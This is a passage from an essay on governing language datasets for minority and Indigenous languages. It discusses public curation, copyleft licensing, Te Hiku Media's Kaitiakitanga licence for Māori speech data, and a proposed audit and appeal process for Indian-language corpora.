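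Some minorities may not want a dataset at all. Kayser-Bril reports fears that a model fluent in Romani, which no government is funding, could help the police eavesdrop on Roma people. Better data would make this problem worse, because a more accurate model would be more useful for eavesdropping.

Defenders of public funding can reply that without it, many small languages would be left with scripture, Wikipedia and machine-translated text, which also represent a language narrowly. An open licence also lets dissenters build on the public dataset. Supporters of Romi Konkani, for example, could add church periodicals and *tiatr* scripts to an official Konkani corpus and publish their own version.

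Critics can answer that this takes money and computing power, and that most developers will use the official version anyway. Elections are also an imprecise way to control a dataset, because people vote on taxes and jobs, not on where to set a perplexity cut-off. A minority can also lose every vote about its own language.

Yew and colleagues warn that companies selling "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models may define sovereignty to suit themselves. They compare this to twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, under which foreign companies controlled production on another country's territory. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies bought access to a resource while AI companies present themselves as supplying one. The comparison still suggests a practical way to test such a deal, by measuring how much skill and technology the country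 gains and tracing where its data go.

Kaur and colleagues reply to part of this. A public dataset covers languages that companies neglect and reduces costs for everybody, including universities and charities. But under CC BY, a large foreign company may take the data and give nothing back. Kaur and colleagues therefore suggest sharing benefits with the communities that contribute, and using copyleft licences for publicly funded datasets. These licences require anyone who shares an adapted version to do so on the same terms.

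The strongest argument for public curation is that governments are elected, but it works only if voters can find out what the government chose. Murray-Rust and colleagues want developers to stop calling their models unbiased and to state a position that others can challenge. A ministry could meet that standard more easily than a company because it has fewer trade secrets to protect. So far, Poland has told its citizens that it favoured official text, but not by how much.

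### Te Hiku Media's licence

In New Zealand, a community controls the data and tools of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. Five tribes in the far north collectively own the broadcaster, according to RNZ (2024). The data and tools come under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word close in meaning to guardianship.

The licence for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's speech tools, allows access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Its writers chose this over a normal open licence because they worry that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from freely available technology as others can. When people donate speech through an app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings. It may use them to improve its own models, but only for purposes that fit the licence and help the language. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors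 keep ownership and that the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance.

These restrictions didn't stop people from contributing. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and recorded over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. AI4Bharat planned to record as much in the field for each Indian language. The resulting Māori software transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and mixed Māori-English speech with 82%, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

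The licence makes work harder for other researchers. Te Hiku Media forbids people from using its transcription tool, Kaituhi, to build Māori datasets or language models. A linguist who wants to study a dialect that Te Hiku's models handle badly may need to transcribe everything by hand.

Guardianship also needs funding. The university researcher Te Taka Keegan decided not to release a Māori voice model publicly and began discussing its guardianship with three tribes. A Wellington company donated hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

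Community control leaves open who speaks for the community. Te Hiku decides whether a request fits Māori values, and its five owners are all northern tribes, so a Māori speaker from the south might reasonably want a say too. Contributors can bargain for a say when they share data. For example, the conditions on one set of recordings shared with Te Hiku included a review of how well its tools handled dialects.

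The licence also can't control Māori speech and text that companies take from the open web. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the broadcaster's evaluation of OpenAI's speech model Whisper, which it calls a case study in colonisation.

Bhashini could offer a similar arrangement to communities that fear surveillance or misuse, but it would have to do so before releasing their data, because it can't take back what it has published under CC BY. It would also need to guarantee access for independent auditors, since otherwise outsiders couldn't check a community's choices any better than they can check a company's.

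### An audit that speakers could use

An audit of a corpus such as Sangraha could begin with a table for each language showing how many tokens each publisher supplied. The table should count all of a ministry's websites as one publisher, name every publisher that supplied more than 1% of the text, and mark those that a state owns or funds. For Manipuri, this would show whether most of the PDF text is official. The auditors should also compare documents with official collections, because private sites copy official wording, as many did in the Chinese part of CulturaX.

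The next part would be a random sample of rejected text, taken separately for each language and filter. Suppose readers check $n$ rejected documents and find no good writing in dialect. The largest share $p$ that such writing could plausibly have, at 95% confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 documents, $p$ is about 1%. If two people each read 300 documents in each of the 22 languages, at two minutes a document, each filter would take 440 hours to check. The readers should come from different regions, since HPLT's two Czech readers disagreed widely about what looked unnatural. For Kashmiri, they could read everything that Setu's filters removed from CulturaX, since the discarded documents were few and very short. Some rejected text will be abusive or private, so the auditors may have to publish short extracts instead of whole documents.

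Annotator guidance is easier to disclose because it already exists. Without naming anyone, a project could publish its instructions, the test that annotators had to pass and the number of annotators from each region. If a model wrote the answers, the project should publish the model's name and the prompts it was given. Critics of PLLuM could then challenge a specific instruction about Polish history.

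The auditors would also need to compare models trained with and without the text in question, to test whether the choices affect a model's answers. They could do this only when one kind of publisher supplies a large share of a language's text, perhaps a fifth. If a language has too little text for a fair comparison, a result from a language with more text would be a rough guide.

Finally, speakers need somewhere to appeal. Bhashini already promises ministries and copyright owners a result within 15 days, and it could promise any speaker a written answer within, say, 60. People should be able to complain by voice and in their own language, since many of those affected can't fill in an English form. A panel that includes speakers of different dialects and excludes anyone who built the dataset would decide each case and publish its reasons. It should weigh the arguments in a complaint, not the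 number of people who sent it, or an organised campaign could take over a small language's dataset.

A Goan might use this route to ask for Konkani texts in Roman script. The panel could order the team to add them in the next release, to label the existing corpus as Devanagari only, or to explain why the corpus should stay as it is. Developers wouldn't have to retrain their existing models, but they could read in the release notes what had changed and why.
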